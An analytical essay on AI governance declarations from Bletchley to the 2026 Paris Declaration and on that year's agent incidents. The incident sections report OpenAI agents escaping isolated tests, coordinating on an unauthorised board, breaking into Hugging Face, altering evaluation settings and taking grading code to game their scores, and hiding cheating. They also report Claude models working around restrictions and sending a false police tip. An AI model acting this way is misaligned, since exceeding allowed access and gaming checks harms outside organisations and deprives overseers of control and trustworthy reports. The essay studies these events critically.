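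Each camp would write a different declaration. The first would name the steps to disaster and set up a treaty to halt development, which goes far beyond anything at Bletchley. Andreessen's camp would write something like Vance's speech. The third would address surveillance, discrimination and badly paid labour, and give the people affected some power to say no. The Paris statement borrows from the last two. Its signatories wanted to protect workers and reduce inequality while also "making innovation in AI thrive", but they gave nobody a right of refusal.

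The New Delhi declaration is closer to Brazil's national strategies, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe them, than to any of the three camps. Those strategies treat AI as a precondition for economic progress and governance mainly as a way to raise productivity. The three manifestos Oldenburg and Papyshev study all come from American authors or organisations, so a debate between them leaves out the view that most of the new signatories probably hold. Three texts are also a small sample, and they say they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Their most useful observation is that each camp treats the future as almost fixed unless governments adopt its remedy. This makes compromise on wording hard, and helps explain why a text that many countries can sign contains no predictions.

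### Correction or missed chance

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the change. It described the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding" and accused interest groups of using them to slow or pause AI. Participants in one Bletchley roundtable had mentioned a possible pause, but the Bletchley declaration recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and restricted nobody, so Vance had little in it to undo.

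A better argument for the change is that more countries took part. Bletchley had 28 countries and devoted little of its programme to harms to society. A summit of ninety has to cover what all of those governments need, and many of them need electricity, trained staff and affordable computing more urgently than a threshold for autonomous replication by AI.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, offered a reply at a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after the declaration's date. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) contains the transcript. Teo said that Singapore builds no aircraft but has to care about how others build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. A country that adopts frontier AI without making it is in the same position. On the same panel, Yoshua Bengio warned about AI agents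 that worked for hours or days with passwords and internet access and had begun to interact with one another in ways he found "a bit concerning". The declaration does not mention agents, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that the Paris summit wasted the consensus built at Bletchley just as company heads were predicting AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Yet he advised against steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals, arguing that a meeting that tried to cover extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion together would produce weak results on all of them. He preferred a separate process in which the countries with advanced AI and testing expertise work on security, partly because narrow rules for a few models would threaten Vance's programme less than broad ones. If he is right, the failure to create that process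 matters much more than the wording of the broad declarations.

Not everyone who called Paris a missed opportunity wanted the catastrophe scenarios back. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* raises concerns including energy use and the power of workers, and it cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in favour of moving away from AI safety as the overarching basis for regulation.

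### Policy moved the other way

In the year between the two summits, governments did more about catastrophe scenarios than in the year before Paris. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 required signatories to examine the risks of CBRN weapons and loss of control, and California passed its law on catastrophic risk that September. Britain kept testing models, and at the New Delhi panel the director of its institute, Adam Beaumont, described its tests before and after release, as well as Inspect, free software that lets outsiders run their own evaluations. Companies continued to publish and revise the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The clearest retreat came three weeks before the Paris summit, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order.

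Cooperation between governments suffered more. No later summit took up the Seoul ministers' plan to agree on thresholds, so each company and legislature set its own. The wording of these declarations has some practical value, because EU legislators copied "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration into the AI Act. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain no comparable phrase about control.

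Some of the measures governments cut back dealt with present harms. Britain's institute stopped working on bias. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These obligations cover uses such as recruitment software and are separate from the duties on frontier models. The same article describes the Trump administration's policy that summer as voluntary and focused on security and adoption.

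## The declarations of autumn 2026

The New Delhi declaration, which ninety countries endorsed in February 2026, did not mention AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Seven months later, leaders signed a text about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Until then, official warnings about loss of control had relied on arguments, laboratory tests and the opinions of scientists and company heads. Governments could now also cite incidents, most of them at OpenAI and Anthropic.

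### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents escaped test environments that were meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days in its timeline of the attack (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

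In another case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Anthropic reported four cases from the same summer in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and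 the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because the victim kept its own records and outsiders examined the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's cases rely more on the company's own account, though a company has little to gain by making up an incident involving a false tip to the police.

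### The UN panel's two readings

On 21 September, the day before world leaders began speaking at the General Assembly, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Yoshua Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned could together lead people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal its makers did not intend, it can act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

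The panel's "default interpretation" of the break-in was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities, a problem that calls for better isolation and monitoring. The panel also considered a more serious possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. That would call for different training, since an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

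The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This was more careful than its preliminary report in July. The press release is less careful when it concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because a company that neglects basic precautions hasn't tested whether they work.

### The Call for Control

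Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international AI rules and planned talks with like-minded governments during the Assembly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). He also backed a Dutch AI safety institute. Within days he signed a joint statement whose list of signatories begins with the leaders of Norway and Finland.

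*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, and the Dutch government released it a day later. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) may count Finland twice, because the Finnish list has 21 national signatories from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, signed for the European Commission.

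The leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems get round the safeguards on tests, exploit weaknesses and gain "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They then made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
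2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The Call refers to "serious risks to safety and security" and says that AI must remain under human control, but it does not describe a catastrophe or explain how a break-in could lead to mass harm. It does not mention biological or nuclear weapons. It mentions capability thresholds without setting any, and gives no likelihood or date for a catastrophe. The leaders were more open about their source than the Bletchley governments, since they referred to events that readers could look up, but they did not name OpenAI, Anthropic or the UN panel.

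The first request has two weaknesses. The leaders addressed it to companies, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. And the July break-in happened during testing, before the agents' public release, so requiring tests before deployment would not have prevented it. Rules on how companies isolate and monitor the systems they test would have been more relevant.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as Stanciuc pointed out. The United States and China lead in building frontier models.

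### Company heads at the Security Council

On 22 September, Donald Trump responded to the General Assembly's warnings about AI. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he called superintelligence, and compared people who expect AI to kill everyone with people who had predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). António Guterres had just asked governments to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI. Days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, after avoiding the word "existential" in his Council speeches of 2024 and 2025.

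France held the Council's presidency that month and convened a meeting on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. France invited Bengio and three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

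Bengio was blunter than he had been in 2025, and told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He said the agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human" and had changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour. That reply is convincing about the incidents, but the experts had validated a break-in, which doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

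Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. He said the race resulted from their own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, shared reporting, licensing of frontier AI, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026). He thought companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. This was a demanding rule for his company, which had failed to contain its own agents two months before. He added that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*,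 2026).

Speaking by video, Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if badly managed. He named two dangers, misuse (for instance by bioterrorists) and models that advance beyond their developers' control. He expected AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within one or two years, or perhaps sooner. This was his second short forecast in an official forum. In July 2023 he had given senators a forecast of two to three years for AI-assisted biological attacks, a different and much narrower ability.

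Amodei mainly proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Such a ban would be easy to accept because it would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540. His second proposal was for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. It addresses the convention's lack of checks on compliance and would be much harder to negotiate. None of the summer's incidents involved biology, so the case for the ban still depends on tests of what models know and on laboratory trials that had not shown a clear benefit to novices.

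Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, was the least alarmed of the four. He said the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he warned against science-fiction imagery and against describing AI as if it were human. He wanted companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and he wanted wider use of open-source AI. Wider use would suit Hugging Face's business, since it hosts open models, but the company also had good reason to ask for traces because it had needed the attacker's logs. At the same meeting, Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

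Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, reached the same conclusion as Rishi Sunak had in 2023. He said the heads of the companies were warning that disaster prevention could not be left to them, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". According to reports of the speech, he argued mostly about the remedy, whereas in 2025 he had attacked the idea of existential risk itself. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that he wanted countries to build their own capacity to understand and use the technology.

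China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more international cooperation and equal weight for development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts the American rejection of international controls with China's call for shared governance. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI but with each state deciding on its own controls, which was closer to the American position than to the Chinese one.

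### Paris, with companies as signatories

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had signed the Call, but France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

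This declaration names the scenarios, which the text that 58 countries signed in Paris the year before did not. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse "including in the cyber and CBRN domains" and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". At Bletchley, governments had used the milder phrase "issues of control". The declaration mentions nuclear weapons only as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), so it covers the use of AI to help build a bomb but not the use of AI in deciding whether to launch one.

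| Question | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Systems get round safeguards and enter real systems; no further steps | Misuse, growing autonomy and misalignment; no steps |
| Actor | "Capable AI systems" | Unnamed misusers, the models, and people who remove safeguards |
| Threshold | "Capability thresholds", none set | None |
| Likelihood or date | None | None |
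| Source | Recent incidents, unnamed; scientists and executives | None |

In September, leaders cited events without describing any disaster. The Paris signatories named the disasters in November but cited no events, and mentioned "serious cyber and AI control incidents" only as something to report in future. For background they referred to earlier political meetings and commitments, including the Call and the September Council meeting, but not to the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report.

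The developers' most useful promise was to have mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". This covers the stage at which the July agents escaped, unlike the Call's demand for tests before deployment. It does not cover a copy running on somebody else's server, the case that writers on loss of control fear most, because that copy is outside the developers' control. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but did not promise to prevent it.

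The governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format.

At earlier summits, companies had made promises in separate documents, but in Paris they signed the same text as heads of government. A company can't dismiss a text it signed as uninformed. However, the companies also helped to settle the wording of their own duties, which may be why developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer, the United States or China. This leaves a gap in the second commitment, to comply with safety standards that "competent national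 authorities" establish or recognise, because the home authorities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft belong to a government that did not sign.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 18 November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had signed both texts, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and listed biohazards among the dangers (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. On 30 November he set out a plan, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

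Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Both declarations had left out self-improvement. Three years earlier, Sunak had placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Burnham said the tipping point "could be near" without giving a probability that people would then lose control, but the tone had clearly changed.

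Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the signatories of the Call and the Paris Declaration, the G20 includes the United States, China and India. Their membership is the plan's main advantage, but also its main difficulty, because the G20 works by consensus and the US government has said that it rejects global control. The New Delhi declaration is an example of a text that all of these countries could accept.

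At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A national law could have bound companies operating in Britain without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

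### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The argument behind these texts has four steps: agents broke rules that their developers had set; the developers failed to notice or stop them in time; more capable agents will do the same on a larger scale; and one day people will be unable to stop them, and the harm will be enormous. The events of 2026 are strong evidence for the first two steps but much weaker evidence for the third, and the fourth is still a forecast.

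In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science set three conditions for an existential threat. The July agents met only the first, outpacing the safeguards. They did not take over a critical system, since electricity and water supplies do not depend on Hugging Face, and they did not avoid being switched off, because people halted the attack. Their motive was also narrow, as they were trying to find out how they were being marked. That is cheating, and cheating at that scale is alarming, but it is some distance from seeking power over people.

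The incidents weaken the older objection that researchers had supplied the motive in many of their experiments. OpenAI had given its agents a cybersecurity test that involved attacking computers, but nobody had told them to attack an outside company.

How much a break-in should raise estimates of the chance of disaster depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose someone put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 10 percent, and was certain that a break-in of this kind would come first if control were lost. If careless testing made such a break-in 90 percent likely even if people never lost control of the agents, the estimate should rise only to about 11 percent. If the break-in were only 30 percent likely in that case, the estimate should rise to about 27 percent. Most of the dispute over the UN panel's brief is about which of these two assumptions is right.

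Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the incident was the predictable result of poor precautions. They say the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery about alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They also argue that attention to abstract loss of control pushes aside corporate liability, which courts know how to apply. They question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and criticise the panel's own lack of transparency.

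Tucker and colleagues are right that liability needs no theory of machine goals. California took that route when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). But they make the panel sound more one-sided than it does in its own press release, which treats the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation. The two diagnoses can also both be true, because a company's negligence doesn't make its AI's inclinations irrelevant.

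Anthropic's Claude also worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which suggests that the tendency comes from how developers train agents and is not peculiar to OpenAI. But Anthropic had also let its models reach the live internet during tests, so poor isolation could also explain the behavior. Once companies cut that access, attempts to escape should become rare or harmless if better isolation is enough, but if training is at fault, agents will keep trying and evaluators will be able to count the attempts.

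Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, used the sceptical question *Is AI really getting out of control?* as a title in September 2026. Delangue's warning about fear-based stories belongs to the same debate. Words such as "escape" and "conspire" may lead readers to infer motives that the logs don't show. Describing the event in plainer words doesn't make it less serious, though. Some 700 programs attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and that would be serious whether or not any of them had motives. Trump's comparison with climate predictions fails because it addresses the forecasts but not the break-in.

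The number of incidents is hard to interpret as well. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned to manage danger through incident reporting. Aviation regulators can learn from near misses partly because they know how many flights took place and how many near misses came before each crash. Outsiders don't know how many tests of AI agents went well, and companies looked harder for incidents after July, so more reports in the autumn don't prove that agents had become more dangerous.

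On 25 September, the Dutch senator Nicolaï asked ministers whether the events of 2026 had led them to revise an assessment from December 2024 (Nicolaï 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*). According to his questions, the Netherlands' two intelligence services and its counterterrorism coordinator had jointly concluded that autonomous AI able to gain control over people was "for now" no threat to national security. They called the chance of such an effect "very small" and expected the danger to come mainly from malicious people using AI. Nicolaï also asked whether security law, which is built around hostile people and states, can deal with a danger that arises from a private company's software when nobody intends harm.

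### What has followed so far

The US government, which refused to sign either text, had already interfered with frontier models more directly than any signatory. Fortune (2026) reported that, over the two months to late July, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune described the process as having few rules and little transparency. A letter that month asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Amodei repeated his call for pacing to the Council and promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but he did not say who would judge when it had slowed enough.

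Incident reporting has the widest support. The Call and the Paris Declaration both ask for it, all four of the Council's briefers asked for some form of it, and Burnham wants it in his compact. It restricts nobody's research and produces evidence that both sides of the argument need. But the Paris signatories promised only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing such reports would help.

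The United States and China took up the same subject bilaterally. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). A channel suits both governments because neither has to accept inspections, limits or a third party. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers as they broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington quickly told them otherwise.

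Bessent's description does not specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report it. Each side also has a reason not to report incidents, because a report reveals what its companies' models can do. A government can pass on only what its companies have told it. Anthropic's report of the false tip reached the Philadelphia police two months after Claude sent the tip.
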